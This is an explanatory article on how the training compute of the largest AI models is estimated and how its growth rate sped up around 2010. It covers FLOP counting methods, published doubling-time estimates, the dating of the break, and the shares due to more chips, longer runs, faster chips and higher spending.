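# Growth of the largest AI training runs since 2010 and the break in the trend

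## What is the size of a training run, and how is it measured?

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. They have estimated it for models going back to the 1950s. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that the training compute of milestone models doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of such estimates, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for the largest language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020.

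An AI model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer takes an example, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, and calculates the model's output (the forward pass). It compares that output with the right answer to get an error score (the loss), then works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss (the backward pass). The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to more examples. A training run is one continuous process of this kind.

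Nearly all of the work in a training run consists of adding and multiplying floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. The unit of work is therefore the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip. Some papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

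OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early attempt to chart the trend, argued that compute per model, the number of operations used to train a single model, was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Chip speeds and data-centre capacities are easier to look up, but the speed of one chip does not show how many chips a developer can put to work together. A larger data centre does not automatically yield a larger model either, because there are limits to how far engineers can split one training job across many chips.

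Later experiments supported the choice of compute as the measure. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models over a wide range of sizes and found that the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, provided that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. Because compute is an input, a FLOP count does not reflect better algorithms, which get more out of the same number of operations.

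### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often do not publish how much computation a training run used, so outsiders estimate it by counting the operations the model's design requires or by calculating how many the hardware could have performed in the training time. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that many accounts treat as the start of deep learning, illustrates both methods.

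Operation counting starts from the cost of one forward pass. For AlexNet that is about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, and the developers went through 1.2 million images 90 times (90 "epochs"). OpenAI calculated:

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 brings in the backward pass. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the backward pass has to compute two sets of derivatives for each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one to pass to the layer before it, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. (The rounded inputs above actually multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷; OpenAI presumably worked from unrounded ones.)

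The hardware-time estimate needs no knowledge of the network. AlexNet took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s:

2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 0.33 is the utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs on many chips.

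The two estimates for AlexNet differ by about 6%, which is closer than usual. OpenAI also estimated four other systems both ways, and the largest gap, for a 2016 search over network designs, was a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI found no gap larger than a factor of 1.7 in its own comparison. This agreement is decent evidence that the assumed utilisation rates are about right, because operation counting does not use them. Utilisation is the least certain number in the other method, so Epoch AI prefers operation counting where the necessary details are available.

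When neither a model's design nor its training hardware is public, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves of benchmark performance against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's scores. This method overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models, so it is a last resort.

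### The rule for language models

For language models, operation counting shrinks to one line:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass uses twice as many, which adds 4.

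*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, applies the rule to its largest model. For 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the result is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half a million times AlexNet's total.

The rule leaves out some of the computation, mainly part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. The formulas that Kaplan and colleagues give imply that the missing share of the forward pass is roughly the number of tokens in view divided by twelve times the model's internal width. For a model 1,600 units wide that reads 1,024 tokens at a time, this is about 5%. The share grows with the length of text in view, so the rule is less accurate for training on very long documents. Researchers also differ on what to count in *N*. Kaplan's team left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, while the later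 Chinchilla study included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so *N* should count only the parameters active per token. *UberWeb* (2026), which still treats 6*ND* as the standard approximation, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. That gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about 31 times as large. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on its scores, needs extra terms for generating those attempts, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out.

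### How wrong the estimates are, and what they omit

OpenAI aimed for its estimates of training compute to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3 for models since 2012, and within a factor of 10 for older ones. Epoch AI grades its estimates by uncertainty. "Confident" means a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. Its figure for GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, is graded speculative. Epoch AI's *Records* lists training compute for only 1,429 of 3,731 models.

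These errors are very large by the standards of most measurement, but they matter less for a trend this steep. When compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth, and random errors in the estimates for individual models largely cancel out over a decade of data. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for such errors by multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two when they calculated their confidence intervals.

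Errors that drift over time change the slope of the trend line. Numerical precision may be one source of such errors, because neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI adjusts for how many bits each number has, and chips run far faster on shorter numbers. Among the hardware in 2018 papers that Epoch AI surveyed, average peak speed was 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. When developers moved to the shorter format, the extra operations counted in full as growth, although each one was less precise.

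The training compute figure is meant to cover only the final run, which produced the released model. Developers usually train many trial versions first, partly to choose settings such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment (the "hyperparameter search"), and they seldom report how much compute these use. The figure also excludes inference, the work of running the model for users after release. In 2018 OpenAI believed that inference already used most of the world's neural-network computing. A developer's total use of chips can therefore grow much faster or slower than its largest run.

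### Exponential growth on a logarithmic scale

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. On a chart with a linear axis tall enough for Grok 4, GPT-3 would sit at less than a thousandth of the full height and AlexNet would be invisible. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of compute, so that each step up the axis is a tenfold increase. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals then appears as a straight line, whose slope gives the growth rate.

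Studies report the growth rate of training compute as a doubling time, a factor per year, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If the doubling time is *T* months, compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) a year, which is 3.61/*T* orders of magnitude.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 | 1.06 | 42 billion times |
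| 5.2 months | 5.0 | 0.69 | 9 million times |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 0.60 | 1 million times |
| 10 months | 2.3 | 0.36 | 4,100 times |
| 21 months | 1.5 | 0.17 | 52 times |

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and Epoch AI's current estimate for language models is 5.2 months. The other three doubling times are from Sevilla and colleagues: 21 months before 2010, about six months after it, and about ten months for a separate group of very large models from late 2015. The last column shows how much small differences matter. Compute that doubles every 5.2 months grows nearly nine times as much over a decade as compute that doubles every 6 months.

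### Which models go into the sample

Much of the difference between such figures comes from which models are counted. The broadest sample in common use is notable models. In its analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI counted a model as notable if its paper had over 1,000 citations, if it set a state-of-the-art result, or if it had historical importance or significant use. Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold to 5,000 and added training cost as a criterion (*Inclusion*). A university model trained on a small budget can qualify, so the slope for this sample describes influential work in general.

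In the same analysis, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Between 2010 and May 2024, training compute grew 4.1-fold a year for notable models and 5.3-fold for frontier models, which compounds to a more than 30-fold difference over the period. The simplest explanation is that the biggest developers pulled away from everyone else, but part of the gap may be an artefact of the data. Epoch AI's database has thinner coverage of the earlier years, which makes it easier for an ordinary model from those years to rank in the top ten.

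The measured growth rate can depend heavily on how the frontier is defined. Epoch AI's earlier definition, which took models whose compute was well above the average of their contemporaries, gives 3.7-fold growth a year on the same data instead of 5.3-fold. Whether one takes the top five or the top twenty models changes little, with growth staying between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year. The result is therefore not very sensitive to Epoch AI's current practice of listing only the top five as frontier models.

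Record-setting models, each of which used more compute than every model before it, are a still narrower group. The sample is tiny, and one unusually large project can distort the trend because no later model counts until it uses more compute than that project. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to records for this reason. In their data, record compute doubled about once a year from late 2015 to 2022 when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used enormous compute for their time, are included. Without them, the doubling time was close to the roughly seven months of the preceding period.

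### What counts as a break

A straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes one growth rate throughout. A structural break is a lasting change in the line, either in its slope or in its level. With *t* for the date of a model and *τ* for the date of the break, one equation covers both cases:

$$\log_{10} C(t) = a + b\,t + \mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau]\,\bigl(\delta + \gamma\,(t-\tau)\bigr) + \varepsilon$$

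Before the break, the bracketed term is zero, and compute follows a line with level *a* and a slope of *b* orders of magnitude per year. From *τ* onwards, the level shifts by *δ* and the slope changes by *γ*. The last term, *ε*, is the scatter of individual models around the line, which includes both real differences and estimation errors. If *δ* is zero and *γ* is not, the line bends without a gap, which is called a kink. A nonzero *δ* produces a jump, with or without a change of slope. A *δ* of 2 means that models at the break use a hundred times the compute expected from the old line.

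Epoch AI compared versions of this equation: a single line, a line with a kink, and a line that can both jump and bend. The more flexible versions always fit past data at least as well as the simpler ones, so the comparison needs a statistical test that penalises extra parameters. But missing a real break can cause large forecast errors. If the doubling time falls from 21 months to 5.2 months at a kink, a forecaster who keeps using 21 months will be too low by a factor of about 170,000 after ten years.

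## When did the growth rate change?

Training compute began growing faster around 2010. For about half a century before that, it roughly kept pace with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Afterwards, training compute doubled about every six months. The evidence comes from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, its 2019 addendum and a much larger 2022 study. The 2018 analysis measured only the fast growth from 2012 onwards. The addendum and the 2022 study both find a break, but they disagree on whether the fast growth began in 2010 or 2012 and on how fast compute has grown since.

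### The first measurements

For OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute of 15 systems, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that DeepMind published in late 2017. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these estimates gave a doubling time of 3.4 months. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute rose more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years would have given about a sevenfold rise. The 300,000-fold rise is consistent with the 3.4-month doubling time, since it equals about 18 doublings, which would take just over five years at that rate.

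Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose papers gave enough detail for an estimate. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore describes the most compute-intensive research of those years. OpenAI listed several important results that used far less compute but left them out of the fit. One was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its developers used about 16 times AlexNet's compute in June 2017, when the 3.4-month trend would have implied more than 100,000 times.

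The 300,000-fold figure also depends on a single doubtful estimate. It implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's table of notable models now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, only 1,400 times AlexNet's total. The lower figure may leave out the games that the program played to generate its training data, which took most of its compute according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. The growth rate depends less on this estimate. A search over network designs that Google published in November 2016 used about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4,700 times AlexNet's total, which implies a doubling every four months from AlexNet to that project.

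The 2018 measurement used only 15 systems, so its margin of error is wide. When Sevilla and colleagues later fitted 31 models from the same years in their own data, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2). The 2018 measurement was therefore about right for its period, and the slower rate they report for the whole decade comes from the later years and from how they treat a few very large models.

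In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 by adding about ten older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Others included NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. The compute used to train these older systems doubled about every two years. Sastry's team concluded that there had been two eras, one up to 2012 that roughly tracked Moore's law and a modern one that far outpaced it. Their addendum reports no statistical test of the date, and 2012 is where the 2018 sample began. The team warned that it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from these data alone.

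### A larger sample

In 2022, Sevilla's team compiled a far larger dataset of 123 milestone systems. They excluded a few that used unusually little compute and fitted separate straight lines to the data from before and after 2010. They then repeated the fits with the boundary at 2012.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2–31.3 |
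| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6–25.0 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.7 |

The intervals come from refitting each line to 1,000 random resamples of the models, so they vary slightly between calculations. Elsewhere in the same paper, the interval for the years before 2010 is 17 to 29 months. The central figure also varies, rounded to 20 months in one place and given as 18 in another. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two periods. The shortest doubling time in the pre-2010 interval is about 16 months, while the longest in the post-2010 interval is about six.

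Sevilla and colleagues also fitted the trend separately for each field, and the results are evidence against the break being caused by a change in the mix of models. A shift from fields that use little compute to fields that use a lot would have steepened the combined trend even if growth within each field was slow. But growth within fields was fast. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 6.0 months among 25 vision systems and every 4.8 months among 36 language systems. The break also appears among record-setting models, though there are very few of them. Their doubling time was 19.9 months for the ten records before 2010 and 7.2 months for the seven between 2009 and 2016.

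Estimates from more recent data put the newer rate close to the 2022 estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated 4.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 5.9 months, using 333 models instead of the original 98. Its later fit to 428 notable models published up to September 2025 gives 4.7-fold growth a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), or a doubling every 5.4 months.

### 2010 or 2012?

The start of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is usually dated to September 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, a photo-recognition contest, by a wide margin. Its developers had trained a large network on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and perform many calculations at once. The date fits OpenAI's history of the period, according to which few people used GPUs for machine learning before 2012, making any of the results on its 2018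 chart difficult to achieve.

Sevilla and colleagues argue for dating the change to 2010, because systems before AlexNet already had the features that made it stand out. Researchers had described the value of GPUs for large models by 2005 and were training image-recognition networks on them by 2006. In 2009 a Stanford group used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with eight in AlexNet, and greatly improved the best results on a standard test of handwritten digits. That year a language model by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues also beat every competitor on a test drawn from the *Wall Street Journal*.

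Speech recognition also turned to deep learning before AlexNet. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop where they suggested that the field would need deep networks to overcome its remaining problems. By 2012 researchers from the four leading speech laboratories had jointly stated that such networks would bring major advances. Sevilla's team takes this as evidence that speech researchers changed their minds sometime between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's ImageNet result.

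OpenAI and Sevilla's team thus disagree about how common GPU training was before 2012. The examples from 2005 to 2009 prove that some groups were doing it, but not that it was already common by 2010, as the paper claims. More importantly, the start of deep learning and the start of fast compute growth are separate events, and most of the arguments above concern the start of deep learning.

In Epoch AI's table, Mikolov's language model of September 2010 took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. AlexNet, two years later, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about nine times as much. Over two years, the older trend's 21-month doubling time gives a factor of 2.2 and the newer trend's 5.6-month doubling time gives a factor of about 20, so the rise between these two models is already well above the older trend. A system published in July 2012, which learned to recognise images without labelled examples, took even more compute than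 AlexNet, at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

As the table of fits shows, moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 barely changes either slope, so a forecaster who only wants the growth rates can ignore the dispute. The gap between the two lines at the boundary does give a clue about the date, though. With the boundary at 2010, the older line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the newer one starts about five times higher, at 10¹⁵, but moving the boundary to 2012 widens the gap to more than thirtyfold. A break in 2012 would need a large jump as well as a change of slope, yet Sevilla and colleagues found what the break equation calls a kink, with no noticeable discontinuity in the data.

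Extending the newer trend line back until it meets the older one gives another estimate of when the growth rate changed. For the 2010 boundary, the gap between the lines is 0.7 orders of magnitude and their slopes differ by about 0.48 a year, so they cross about a year and a half before 2010. The 2012 boundary gives nearly the same crossing point, somewhere in 2008 or 2009. This estimate uses the paper's rounded figures, and with so few older models the true date could be several years away. It leans towards 2010 rather than 2012, and a start slightly before 2010 would fit at least as well.

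The growth rate may not have changed on an exact date. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that the difference between growth before and after 2010 could also reflect a smooth acceleration over decades. It tested for acceleration only on models from 2010 onwards, so those tests cannot show whether the change around 2010 was sudden or gradual. Researchers would need many more estimates of training compute for models from the 1990s and 2000s to tell which it was. Sevilla's team had 19 estimates for the entire period from 1952 to 2009.

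### How good are the older data?

Nineteen models in 58 years is about one every three years, and the individual estimates are poor. OpenAI gives a margin of a factor of ten for older systems because computers varied so much and many old papers leave out hardware details. Where possible, its researchers rebuilt the old models in software and counted the operations.

The earliest systems also have little in common with later ones. The first entry in Our World in Data's chart of the amount of data used to train AI systems is Theseus, a maze-solving machine that stored on-or-off states in relay circuits. The chart lists 40 data points for it. Drawing a single trend line from such machines to the neural networks of the 2000s assumes that "training" meant much the same thing throughout.

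Hindsight also affects the choice of systems. A system from the 1960s counts as a milestone largely because later researchers built on it, and the systems they remembered did not necessarily use the most compute. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger sample to make the pre-2010 doubling time slightly longer. Obscure papers are easier to find from recent decades than from the distant past, so extra small models would mostly lower the later end of the pre-2010 trend line. That would slightly increase the contrast with the years after 2010.

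Despite these problems, the average growth rate before 2010 is fairly secure because the period is so long. The fitted line rises by about 9.8 orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2009. If the estimates at one end were all too high or too low by a factor of ten, the doubling time would be about 19 or 24 months instead of 21. A six-month doubling time would have multiplied compute by about 10³⁵ over the same period, and no plausible error in the estimates could account for a difference that large. The data are much less informative about changes within the period, such as whether growth was already speeding up in the 1990s.

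The same limitation applies to OpenAI's finding about AI winters, the periods when funding for AI and interest in it collapsed. Histories of the field usually describe booms and busts, but Sastry's team saw little sign of them in the compute series. The series has about ten systems spread over half a century, so a slump of several years could easily fall between two data points. It also covers only models that learn from data, so it leaves out expert systems, which were built from hand-written rules and attracted substantial investment in those decades.

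The winters might also leave little trace because hardware kept getting cheaper. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, a project with half the budget reaches a given size only two years late, a delay too short to see in five decades of data accurate to a factor of ten. The finding is therefore good evidence that no winter stopped the long-run growth of compute, but it cannot show how much the winters slowed research at the time.

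### Comparison with Moore's law

The older doubling time of 21 months is close to the two years of Moore's law, which people often apply loosely to computing speed as well as to transistor counts. For half a century, the compute used to train notable models grew about as fast as hardware improved, as one would expect if project budgets stayed roughly flat and researchers used better machines as they arrived.

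Hardware improvement did not accelerate after 2010 to match the new trend in training compute. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) estimates that compute per dollar rose between 50-fold and 200-fold over the preceding fifteen years, doubling every 24 to 32 months. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years (about 20 months) since 2023. Both rates are similar to the old trend in training compute and far slower than the new one.

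According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), most of the growth in compute since 2010 has to come from higher spending. A doubling every six months multiplies compute by 16 in two years. If chips become twice as good in that time, developers must spend eight times as much, so spending nearly triples every year. By this calculation, hardware progress could account for almost all of the growth before 2010 but for only one of the four doublings in each two-year period since.

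### How much difference did the break make?

Comparing AlexNet with Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run, shows the scale of the break most clearly. The steps below are arithmetic on two of Epoch AI's estimates, not a trend fitted to the models in between.

1. **Growth in compute:** 5.0 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.06 × 10⁹, or about a billionfold.
2. **Time elapsed:** 30 September 2012 to 9 July 2025 is 12.8 years, or 153 months.
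3. **Growth per year:** (1.06 × 10⁹)^(1/12.8) ≈ 5.1.
4. **Doubling time:** a billionfold rise is about 30 doublings, and 153 ÷ 30 ≈ 5.1 months.
5. **Growth on the pre-2010 trend:** 2^(153/21.3) ≈ 2^7.2 ≈ 150.

If compute had kept doubling every 21 months from AlexNet's level, a run in July 2025 would have used about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one seven-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. Developers passed that amount in December 2014 with SNM-skip, a language model trained with 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

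The estimated growth rate does not depend much on the inputs. If the Grok 4 estimate were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, growth would be between 4.7-fold and 5.5-fold a year. Starting from the larger image-learning system of July 2012 gives 4.9-fold, and starting from Mikolov's language model of 2010 gives 4.7-fold. Epoch AI's fit to all 428 notable models also gives 4.7-fold.

Comparisons between two models can mislead when one of them was small for its time. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* describes Google's Word2vec as around a billion times smaller than the frontier models of 2024. Word2vec, a 2013 language model, was trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but a language model published in January 2013 had already used 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 90 times as much. The increase from that model to the 2024 frontier is closer to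 ten-million-fold.

A summary of the 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues has a similar problem. It gives the growth in training compute since 2010 as a factor of 10 billion, but the line they fitted to all models rises only about 60-million-fold between 2010 and 2022. Growing by a factor of 10 billion in twelve years would require a doubling every 4.3 months, well below their interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. The larger figure presumably comes from comparing a modest model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022. AlexNet is a fairer starting point for measuring growth up to Grok 4, because it was close to the largest training run of its year.

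## Why did growth speed up?

Training compute grew faster after 2010 mostly because developers began to use more chips for each model and to run them for longer. Chips also became faster, but they had been doing so for decades. The formula behind the hardware-time estimate for AlexNet makes it possible to measure these contributions separately:

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, the utilisation, and the training time in seconds. The growth factors of these quantities also multiply. If a developer uses twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, for 1.5 times as long, compute rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the share of growth due to one quantity is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. In this example,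 the extra chips account for log 2 ÷ log 4.5, or 46%, of the increase.

The 2018 analysis by OpenAI includes chip counts and training times for several early systems. With its assumed utilisation of 33%, they give these totals:

| System | Chips | Peak speed per chip (10¹² FLOP/s) | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| VGG (2014) | 4 | 5.1 | 15 | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ |
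| Xception (2016) | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

VGG and Xception are image-recognition networks, and the last row is Google's search over network designs. From AlexNet to that search, the number of chips rose 400-fold, their speed 2.66-fold and the duration of training 5.09-fold, for a combined increase of about 5,400-fold. More chips therefore account for about 70% of the growth, longer training for 19% and faster chips for 11%. These shares depend heavily on the endpoint. If the comparison stops at Xception, the share due to more chips falls to 50%.

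### How developers learned to use more chips

OpenAI attributes the growth up to 2018 partly to custom hardware, but mainly to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In 2012, for example, developers could not simply buy 800 chips and train a network 400 times as large as before. OpenAI divides the period into stages, each with its own limit on the size of a run.

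Before 2012, most machine-learning researchers used central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in every computer, which have a few powerful cores. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit neural networks better because training consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications are independent, so a GPU can do many at once. Switching to GPUs made training much faster, but a developer can only make that switch once. On its own, it would have sped up growth only briefly, but growth has stayed fast for about fifteen years.

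From 2012 to 2014, most of the systems in OpenAI's analysis were trained on one to eight GPUs, which fit in a single machine. Their runs used roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Larger runs required many GPUs, and few groups had the software and networks to coordinate them. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of examples. The GPUs then average the adjustments they have calculated and apply the result to every copy before the next batch begins.

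Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, and their runs reached about 10²¹ FLOP. Diminishing returns from larger batches limited the scale of these runs. The examples in a batch are used to estimate which adjustment would reduce the model's error. The random error in that estimate falls only with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Once the estimate is good enough, adding chips to process larger batches barely reduces the number of adjustments the model needs. The chips also have to exchange results after every batch, which takes time.

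Several developments raised this limit in 2016 and 2017. Researchers found ways to train with much larger batches. Faster connections cut the time chips spent exchanging results, and Google introduced its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. Some researchers also chose tasks that were easy to split across chips. In an architecture search, a program tries many network designs, which different chips can train with little communication. In expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a program plays games against itself and learns from the moves that a deeper search recommends. Separate machines can play those games at the same time.

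The search in the table reached its record size by training 12,800 small networks. OpenAI's operation count implies about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for each, a third of AlexNet's total. Some of the very fast growth that OpenAI measured up to 2018 therefore came from projects that were easy to divide, whereas training one very large network across hundreds of chips was harder.

Developers have since solved that problem on a much larger scale. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the search's 800 GPUs with the 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips Meta used for its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The twentyfold increase understates the engineering progress, because all of Meta's chips trained a single model.

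### The sources of growth since 2018

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into the same factors. It took the ten largest models at each point in time and fitted separate exponential trends to the number of chips, the duration of training and the speed per chip.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
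| Duration | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The shares are calculated from the central estimates and add up to more than 100% only because of rounding. They are uncertain. If the number of chips grew at the lowest rate in its range and the other factors grew at their central rates, chips would account for about 35% of the growth. At the highest rate in the range, they would account for 46%. The same calculation for duration gives 27% to 38%. These ranges overlap, so the increase in chips was probably, but not certainly, the largest source of growth.

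Multiplying the three factors gives:

1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.65

Epoch AI directly estimates that training compute for these models grew 4.17-fold a year, with a range of 3.74 to 4.62. Over six years, growth at that rate multiplies compute by about 5,300, compared with about 2,300 at 3.65-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap between the two rates to missing data, since developers may disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, or the reverse. When it fitted a trend to the product of all three values, using only models that had all of them, it found growth of 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

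Utilisation may also have contributed. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small. Since no chip can exceed its peak speed, a developer that already achieves 40% of that speed can gain at most another factor of 2.5.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the top five and top fifteen models and found no statistically significant differences, although the share due to more chips was 48% rather than 40% with the top five. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year. The other results were much the same for any starting year from 2017 to 2019.

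Growth of 1.41-fold a year means doubling every two years, which is close to how fast training compute grew before 2010. Almost all of the difference between the old trend and the new one therefore comes from using more chips for longer.

Recent data suggest that the combined growth in the number and speed of chips is now faster than its average since 2018. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The combined figure from the table is only 2.4-fold a year. But a data centre's capacity is an upper limit on what one run there can use, and its owner may divide it among many jobs.

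### How much came from higher spending?

Using more chips or running them for longer costs more, and a faster chip may also have a higher price. To separate spending from technical progress, one can write training compute as the cost of the run times the number of operations per dollar.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of training 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Their main measure covers hardware and energy for the final training run. Hardware remains useful after a run, so they charged each run only for the value its chips lost during training. They assumed that a chip loses 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear, so the hardware loses about 8% of its starting value over a three-month run. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although buying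 the hardware would have cost $800 million.

| Measure of cost | Growth per year | 90% interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost, plus energy | 2.4-fold | 2.0–2.9 | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0-fold | 2.4–3.7 | 22 |
| Renting the chips from a cloud provider | 2.5-fold | 2.1–3.1 | 36 |
| Buying the hardware outright | 2.5-fold | 2.1–3.0 | 40 |

The first version of the paper gave the same central figure of 2.4, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cottier and colleagues consider them accurate only to within a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so they estimate the chips' cost from production costs and the prices of similar GPUs. This explains why leaving out TPUs changes the result.

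Price-performance, or computing speed per dollar of hardware, has improved much more slowly than spending has risen. Cottier's team used a rate of 1.38-fold a year, and a later Epoch AI estimate is 1.35-fold (90% interval 1.25 to 1.47). Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such estimates often use peak speed with 32-bit numbers, although modern training typically uses numbers with fewer bits.

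In the price data that Cottier and colleagues collected, Nvidia's P100 of 2016 cost $5,699 and had a peak speed of 19 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The A100 of 2020 cost $15,000 and reached 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Speed rose 16-fold and price 2.6-fold, so each dollar bought about six times as much speed, an improvement of 1.6-fold a year.

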